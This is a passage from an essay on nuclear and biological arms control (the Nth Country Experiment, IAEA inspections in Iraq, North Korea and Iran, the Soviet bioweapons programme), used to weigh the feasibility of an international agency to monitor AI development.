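The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and held one-year posts there, to work on the problem half-time. Robert Selden, an army officer with an equally new doctorate, joined them full-time in March 1965. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the official account edited by the weapons designer James Frank, includes their own descriptions of how little they had known. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, but had once seen a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken a single semester. All he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. He had crammed nuclear physics for his job interview and found it odd that the interviewer didn't mind his ignorance.

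Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant yield", which a small nation could build in small numbers to gain influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified, but they needed security clearances because American law treated any weapon design as secret, whoever thought of it. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that, because they worked among people who knew the answers, the laboratory made them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case somebody gave something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

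The committee acted as the imaginary country's technicians. When the physicists wanted a calculation or an experiment, they described exactly what they needed, and laboratory staff sent back a result based on published techniques but volunteered nothing else. Frank compared the staff to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes and doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

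The work went slowly. At first the physicists put off asking questions that might make them look foolish, and they kept underestimating how long the rest would take. They also chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, the plutonium type dropped on Nagasaki, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They thought they could have finished a design for a uranium bomb like the Hiroshima one much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design said a real government might care more about quick results. The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and handed in their final report a year later. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper and gave them a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The design and report took about three years of one person's full-time work.

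### Whether the bomb would have worked

Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. For a long time that recollection was the best public evidence of success, because the Department of Energy had blacked out the technical conclusions before releasing the summary report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought this evidence was insufficient. In the surviving fragments of the review, the laboratory's calculations differ from two of the team's figures, and the reviewers call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima. He concluded that nobody should cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

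Later releases answer part of this objection. In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, posted a censored version of the briefing that Dobson and Selden gave to the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. In the introduction Frank told officials that they could openly say that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. A State Department notice also called the design "workable". So the laboratory regarded the experiment as a success, a judgment Wellerstein could not find in the summary report. His doubt about the yield remains, since nobody built the bomb. But even if it had been several times weaker than Hiroshima's, three people would still have designed a nuclear bomb largely from library sources.

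Frank put the three physicists in the top quartile of Americans with doctorates in physics and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, including two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Above all, they knew that a bomb was possible. General Groves had told Congress in 1945 that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off", and that the world's physicists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. Burr (2003) uses Groves's remark in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* to explain why every later programme started ahead of the first one.

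### What the experiment left out

In the preface to the summary report, Frank names two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile. It has to make the source material, probably plutonium from a reactor, and design the weapon. The experiment dealt with only part of the weapon's design. Under the rules, the physicists had to assume that somebody could make any material into any shape, which removed engineering and fabrication from the problem.

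According to the National Security Archive, an appendix on costs put the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. By comparison, the design had taken the equivalent of three annual salaries, plus the laboratory's help.

The 15 or 20 nuclear powers that Kennedy warned of never appeared. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) counts nine, five of which have joined since the experiment began. (South Africa also built a few bombs and then dismantled them.) The article concludes that the limit was access to plutonium and uranium. That explanation is too simple, because many countries that could have paid for the plants to produce these materials had allies to protect them, had signed treaties, or did not want a bomb. Still, many more states could have acquired the knowledge to design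 a bomb than ever built one.

### Tacit knowledge and "uninventing" the bomb

Even a country with both the material and the textbooks might lack the tacit knowledge needed to build a bomb, the part of know-how that no manual contains. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could teach by letter. Such skills are lost when the people who have them die, even if the written knowledge survives. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for, for example, two generations, the weapons would be "uninvented" in the sense that a country that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work. The argument challenges the common belief that nobody can ever get rid of a dangerous technology once people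 know how to make it.

The evidence begins with how badly the Los Alamos physicists underestimated the job, which MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the article. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had understood the nuclear physics fairly well from the start, but they had wrongly expected the engineering to be routine.

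MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines left out important physics, and that a new colleague might need ten years of training. One had tried and failed to write a secret textbook of weapons design. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. MacKenzie admits that this testimony needs some caution, because the laboratories were fighting a ban on nuclear tests at the time and so had a reason to stress how much they depended on experience. They were also designing compact, highly refined weapons, which require more judgement than a crude bomb.

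The spread of the bomb to other countries also tests whether good documents are enough for a country to copy a bomb quickly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi add that Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

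Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents when it opened in 1952, but its own first two bombs failed in 1953, and one of them left its test tower standing.

None of these cases isolates the effect of missing skills. Livermore failed partly because it deliberately tried something new instead of copying. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and no one can say how much of the four years went on that rather than on relearning what Los Alamos knew. MacKenzie also concedes that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. He and Spinardi add that later programmes know roughly how difficult the task is and can borrow skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons, and that there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear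 Disarmament*, builds on their idea to ask how disarmament could last, but accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons whatever the cost.

The most defensible claim is therefore that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Press reports say that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme. But the delay may be short. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian centrifuges kept breaking because technicians had assembled them with bare hands and traces of sweat unbalanced them. No manual had warned the engineers, who found the cause by trial and error, probably after a few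 weeks.

The Livermore experiment fits this picture better than it first seems to, because it excluded engineering and fabrication, which made up most of the work that had swelled Los Alamos to 3,000 people. Frank himself told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought passing on understanding was much harder. The experiment does count against the idea that a newcomer needs a master to learn from. Dobson and Selden had none, yet they developed enough judgement to design a credible first bomb, though not one of the refined weapons that the interviewed designers had in mind.

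### Nuclear secrets and public AI

Bomb-making is less secret than people often claim when they reject the nuclear comparison on the grounds that AI is public. By 1967 trained outsiders could work out a design for themselves, and governments openly taught much of the related know-how. Carrigan finds that almost every successful nuclear state sent some of its first scientists abroad to train, often under a civil energy programme. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran his country's Atomic Energy Board.

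It is probably overstated for AI too. If papers and courses covered everything about building frontier models, companies would not depend on the few hundred elite engineers and data scientists whom Ferguson counts among the limits on the race. Training more of them is possible, as nuclear states found, but it takes time.

This weakens the second premise of the case against control, that whoever has the know-how can build the technology. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons had some success even though the knowledge had been leaked, taught and independently rediscovered, because controlling fissile material did not depend on keeping physics secret. The same could be true of AI if building it requires compute that can be controlled as fissile material was.

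Nuclear weapons and AI do differ in how easily people can acquire the know-how. Almost sixty years later, American officials still withhold even the list of public works that the Livermore physicists read, whereas AI researchers can normally publish what they like. AI is also easier to practise. A student can train a small model on a rented chip and find out within hours whether an idea works, but a bomb designer can't run a nuclear test without fissile material. This difference is smaller at the frontier, because people learn to handle the difficulties of very large training runs mainly by carrying them out, and few organisations have the compute. Restricting chips may therefore slow the spread of skill as well as the building of models.

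A larger difference is that software can supply skill that people would otherwise have to learn. Dennis gives an example from biology, a method for copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. AI know-how can very easily be packaged in this way. Soviet scientists with a detailed description of the bomb still needed four years to reproduce it, but someone who obtains the weights of a trained model, for example by theft, has a working model at once if they have enough compute to run it. They may not learn from it how to build the next one.

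Nobody has built AGI yet, so today's developers don't know that it can be done. Los Alamos was in the same position with the atomic bomb in 1943, whereas the Livermore physicists in 1964 knew that a bomb was possible. Public knowledge covers how to make existing kinds of model, and it may or may not be enough for AGI. But Groves's point about the bomb would also apply to AGI. Once one laboratory had succeeded, every other would know that it could be done, even if the first kept its methods secret.

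## Nuclear inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

While Dobson and Selden were designing their bomb at Livermore, diplomats were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It requires states to account for their uranium and plutonium but does little to restrict knowledge.

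### What the inspectors count

The treaty is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and can expect some help with it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

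Inspection works much like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the state's records. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because specks of dust too small to see can reveal how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and used nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with outside information such as satellite images and news (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools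 to International AI Governance*, 2026). A state that lies therefore has to keep its reports consistent with both the inspectors' findings and the outside information.

The IAEA also sets itself targets for noticing a loss. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb:

| Material | One significant quantity | Target for detecting a loss |
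|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of the useful isotope | One month |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of the useful isotope | One year |

The agency's powers are narrow. A state may legally enrich uranium to any level if it declares the material and uses it peacefully. Under the standard agreement, inspectors mostly visit sites that the state has declared. They can ask to see others but cannot force entry. The IAEA also cannot punish anyone, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. Its 35-country board can find a state in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members, the same five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, can each veto such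 a measure. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

President Kennedy warned that there could be as many as 25 nuclear states. There are now nine, and only North Korea built its first bomb after joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty may have been less effective than it looks, because the states that didn't want a bomb were the most willing to sign. Many had reasons besides the treaty not to build one. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to shut down weapons programmes. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Many other countries had no enemy that a bomb would have deterred.

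The treaty probably helped most where neighbours were willing to hold back only if the others did. Inspections gave them a way to check, and the treaty gave suppliers of nuclear equipment a rule to cite when they refused a sale. Argentina and Brazil show how inspections can help neighbours, although both began outside the NPT. Both had run secretive enrichment programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. But civilian governments had already replaced military ones in both countries, so better relations came before the inspections. Nobody can say how much of the gap between 25 and nine is due to the treaty.

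The other reasons countries had for not building nuclear weapons would do less to limit an AI race, because the weapons bring in no money and most countries lost little by going without them.

### Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, the Iraqi government secretly began trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors never entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The inspectors accounted for all the material Iraq had declared, so their audit found nothing wrong.

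One of Iraq's methods separated uranium with huge magnets. The Manhattan Project had used it, and the United States later abandoned it as inefficient and published most of the details. Suppliers and intelligence agencies were looking for more modern equipment and largely missed it. This is some of the best nuclear evidence for the claim that public know-how defeats control, because an old, wasteful and well-documented method let a state avoid the technology that others were watching. (An AI developer might similarly make do with a large number of older chips.)

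Iraq also tried to exploit the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a rushed project to turn its declared reactor fuel into a single bomb before the inspectors came back.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. The 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere, and in June they photographed trucks carrying parts of the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had not yet made enough material for a bomb, though it might have within a few years. Inspectors then dismantled the programme. They could do so because Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, conditions that few agreements can count on.

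The IAEA's members responded to the failure with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice.

By 2003 detection had improved greatly. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, partly to stop such a programme, and found none. The inspectors' accurate findings couldn't restrain a government unwilling to believe them, just as intelligence about Germany had failed to satisfy General Groves.

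### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a chemist can work out when a sample was last purified. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over about three years. North Korea therefore probably had more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could tell how much more. American satellite photographs also showed two sites, apparently for nuclear waste, that North Korea had tried to disguise.

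In February 1993 the agency demanded to see these sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul, the South Korean capital, to North Korean artillery. Instead, the two governments made a deal in which North Korea shut down the reactor and left its spent fuel under IAEA watch, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

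The deal lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which could produce material for a bomb without the reactor, and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests.

Detection worked very well in North Korea. Inspectors caught a false declaration within a year of arriving, more than 13 years before the country's first nuclear test. But no state was willing to accept the consequences of acting on that warning, and the treaty's exit clause gave North Korea a procedure for ending the inspectors' rights altogether. The freeze was a partial success because it bought time by keeping the reactor idle for eight years, and it would have been a greater success if the governments had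 used those years to settle their dispute.

### The Khan network

Part of North Korea's enrichment technology came from a private dealer. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that was developing centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan with copied designs and a list of suppliers, and became head of its enrichment programme. From the 1980s he also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His partners included European engineers, trading companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts.

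The IAEA did not find Khan's network. It mainly tracks nuclear material, and Khan was selling machines. American and British intelligence services infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. That December Libya gave up its programme and handed over what it had bought, including drawings of a bomb. Most of the centrifuge parts were still in their crates. Libya had paid for an almost complete package of know-how and equipment and had got very little of it to work, which supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point that skill is hard to pass on in writing.

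Enforcement against the dealers was weak. Khan confessed on television in 2004, received a pardon the next day and never faced a foreign court. The Security Council then required all states to pass laws against such trade, because the NPT binds governments and Khan's suppliers were mostly companies. A similar gap in an AI treaty would matter more, because private companies build AI.

### Iran

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Khan's network had supplied the centrifuge designs. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't.

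The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for sanctions relief. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the aim was to lengthen Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to get a bomb after deciding to build one, to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the workshops that make centrifuges.

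The agency continued to measure the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. No other state without nuclear weapons has made such material under the treaty. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent is most of the work of reaching the 90 per cent used in a typical weapon. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are the useful isotope. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90.

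The table above gives a rough idea of how many bombs Iran could make from the stock. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so 440.9 kg is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the same figure.

The agency's May 2025 assessment contained clear evidence that Iran had hidden nuclear work in earlier years but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

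The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to a think tank estimate quoted in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). They also left outsiders without most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 would have brought the inspectors back, but Iran cancelled it in November. By February 2026, inspectors had seen none of the bombed sites, though they had seen all the undamaged ones except a power station in the early stages of construction. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Without access, the agency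 couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The new war has done less damage to the nuclear programme than the strikes of 2025. The IAEA saw wrecked entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. In June 2026 American officials described a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). By November the talks were deadlocked.

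Nobody outside Iran can now say for certain where the uranium is, though the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. The only inspections in the most recent quarter were at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency says it does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

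Iran justifies its refusal by the same transparency-security trade-off that worried Moscow in 1946. In November it told other IAEA members that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would learn whatever inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. Western governments call this stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran may well be using the danger as an excuse, but two bombing campaigns in nine months have made the danger much more credible.

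The Security Council is divided over Iran. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia and China voting against. A week later, both countries vetoed a resolution to restore a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

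Inspectors tracked Iran's declared material very well until June 2025, when bombing meant to enforce the rules destroyed their ability to do so. The strikes probably set back enrichment at the known plants, but nobody can now find a stock of uranium that had been measured almost to the kilogram. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) adds that this makes diplomacy harder, because negotiators who depend on their own governments' intelligence have no agreed facts to start from. Other governments may also notice that Iran was bombed while it was declaring its uranium, and that North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has not been bombed.

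### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

People who want an "IAEA for AI" usually mean a body that would know where the largest data centres are, inspect them and check the models inside against agreed safety standards. Brundage, who favours the idea, thinks it needs access to those sites and a reputation for caring only about facts. The IAEA largely had both in Iran, but they didn't prevent the strikes there. Brundage's essay, written during the strikes, notes that "bombs are still falling". Iran disputes the IAEA's reputation, and *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran accused the director general of partiality after the finding against it. Brundage concludes that an IAEA for AI may be necessary but can't tell governments what to do when a state refuses to follow the rules. It would work best against dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid,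 such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Wasil reaches a similar view and also cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to any member at 12 hours' notice. The organisation found in 2021 that Syria had broken the chemical weapons treaty and suspended some of its rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Better inspection rights were the right remedy for what went wrong in Iraq, but the Syrian case shows that they don't solve the problem of enforcement. Wasil also expects compliance to vary with politics, and so would design an AI agreement to gain time for safety research rather than to last forever. The North Korean freeze and the Iranian deal suggest that this is realistic, since both held for several years before collapsing after a change of government in Washington.

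Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to make a weapon. In AI, an agency could probably watch the ten largest data centres, but watching the largest thousand would be much harder. It might never notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Breakout times might also be far shorter than in the nuclear case, possibly hours or minutes for some changes, though Brundage stresses that nobody knows. If so, a plan that depends on a year of warning, as the Iranian deal did, would be useless. Trustworthy AI auditors might help an agency keep up.

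Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible counterparts for AI. Independent researchers could build a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping records without anyone's permission, and she rates this as highly feasible. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states must submit, gets a low rating for a political reason, which is that no organisation has the power to demand one. The easiest tools to set up are also the easiest to get around. North Korea's own declaration was false, and published information did not reveal what Iraq was doing at Tuwaitha. These tools would be more useful for following companies that already publish a great deal than for finding a covert project.

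The accounting methods would work fairly well for chips, since inspectors could seal and film them and compare a factory's sales with the buyers' inventories. Brundage thinks the supply of chips is much easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is a little loose, since it compares companies that supply the chip industry with countries that have bombs, but his point holds because more than a dozen countries have enriched uranium.

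Nuclear inspectors also rely on physical traces of past activity. Inspectors in North Korea could date a plutonium separation years afterwards from a trace of americium, and a speck of dust can show how far somebody enriched uranium. A chip keeps no comparable trace of the models it has trained, and an operator can delete the computer's records. An AI agency would therefore find it much harder to discover past violations and would have to rely more on continuous monitoring. Krawec suggests using satellites to estimate a data centre's energy use from its heat, which might help, but heat doesn't reveal what the chips are computing.

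The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material has no stable equivalent for AI chips. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary businesses. Civilian use would also make suspicious behaviour harder to recognise. In September 2026, the EU told the IAEA's board that it saw "no credible civilian justification" for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, but a company with 100,000 advanced chips has an obvious civilian justification for them.

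The largest difference is who would have to submit to inspection. The NPT lets the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons and concentrates inspections on other countries, which is partly why those powers support it. An agreement to stop the leading AI projects would have to begin with the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. Neither could expect the Council to act against the other, so each would have to rely on its own ability to detect and punish cheating.

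## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspectors

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium because every nuclear bomb needs one or the other. Biological weapons have no such scarce input. Hospitals and farms need research into the diseases that could be used as weapons, and ordinary journals publish much of it. Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that equipment that could produce a weapon also makes medicines, dairy products and alcoholic drinks, and that satellite images of the buildings that house it reveal very little. If public know-how and dual-use equipment make a technology impossible to control, that should be evident with biological weapons.

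### What the Convention forbids

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them as weapons. Research on vaccines and other defences remains legal, so whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty can depend on the purpose of its work.

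The British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspection. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Convention still has no inspectorate, only a small support office.

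This caused little alarm in the West, where many officials thought they were giving up a useless weapon. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that Nixon's announcement left the impression that the American programme had failed to produce usable weapons, when it had succeeded. Governments closed intelligence desks and moved their experts to other work. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. The Biological Weapons Convention looked like an easy case of this kind, but Soviet leaders had come to think the weapons were valuable.

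### A secret expansion

In 1971, months before they signed the Convention, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928. The documents that would explain why are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, pieces together an answer, largely from interviews with scientists who had worked in the programme. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Stalin, and some leading biologists wanted money to catch up. They were not especially interested in weapons, but they knew an appeal to military need was the best way to get the money. The generals were inclined to copy any new technology they thought the Americans had. The leadership also thought it could probably keep the programme secret, and secrecy would leave rivals with no defence against the new weapons.

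Many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme. The United States was partly to blame, because until mid-1971 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. In the fullest history of the Soviet effort, published in 2012, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. After interviewing former officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found the American programme it suspected, but without inspectors the United States had no good way to show that it did not exist.

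At its height the Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, some under the Ministry of Defence and others under the ministries of health and agriculture. The largest part was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973 that took its direction from the military. Many of its plants made medicines and veterinary products, some for export, but Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of them. He puts the cost of Biopreparat's first 15 years at 1.5 billion roubles or more, which was modest compared with nuclear weapons. At least seven or eight factories stood ready to start mass production if a major war seemed likely, so the country did not need enormous stocks that somebody might find.

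Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. New staff believed they were doing ordinary research on diseases. At the second level, their superiors told them the work was for defence against American weapons. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level. Few people ever knew everything that went on in their own institute. The KGB watched the staff, censors controlled the press, and scientists who objected had nobody to tell.

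### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. That autumn a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and American analysts re-examined satellite images from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. They concluded that the site had released anthrax into the air.

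US intelligence analysts were right about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but could not prove it. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount how the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. Meselson was sceptical because most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present the tainted-meat explanation in the United States, and a year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The American case was also weakened because the Reagan administration had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, found unsubstantiated.

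The Soviet government never let foreign investigators into the city. Meselson's team got there in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved, and saw autopsy slides showing that victims had inhaled the anthrax. On a second visit, the team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published this in 1994 but still thought that the leak might have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows. Intelligence analysts and former Soviet insiders disagreed. So even proof that a military laboratory had released anthrax did not settle for everyone whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

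### The defectors

Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the programme was thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. The US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations during the 1980s but underestimated their scale.

In October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Kremlin papers to show that the Politburo member in charge of military industry then sent President Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. A group of officials also drafted talking points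 for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, including "We have no biological weapons." Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times in just over a year. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it.

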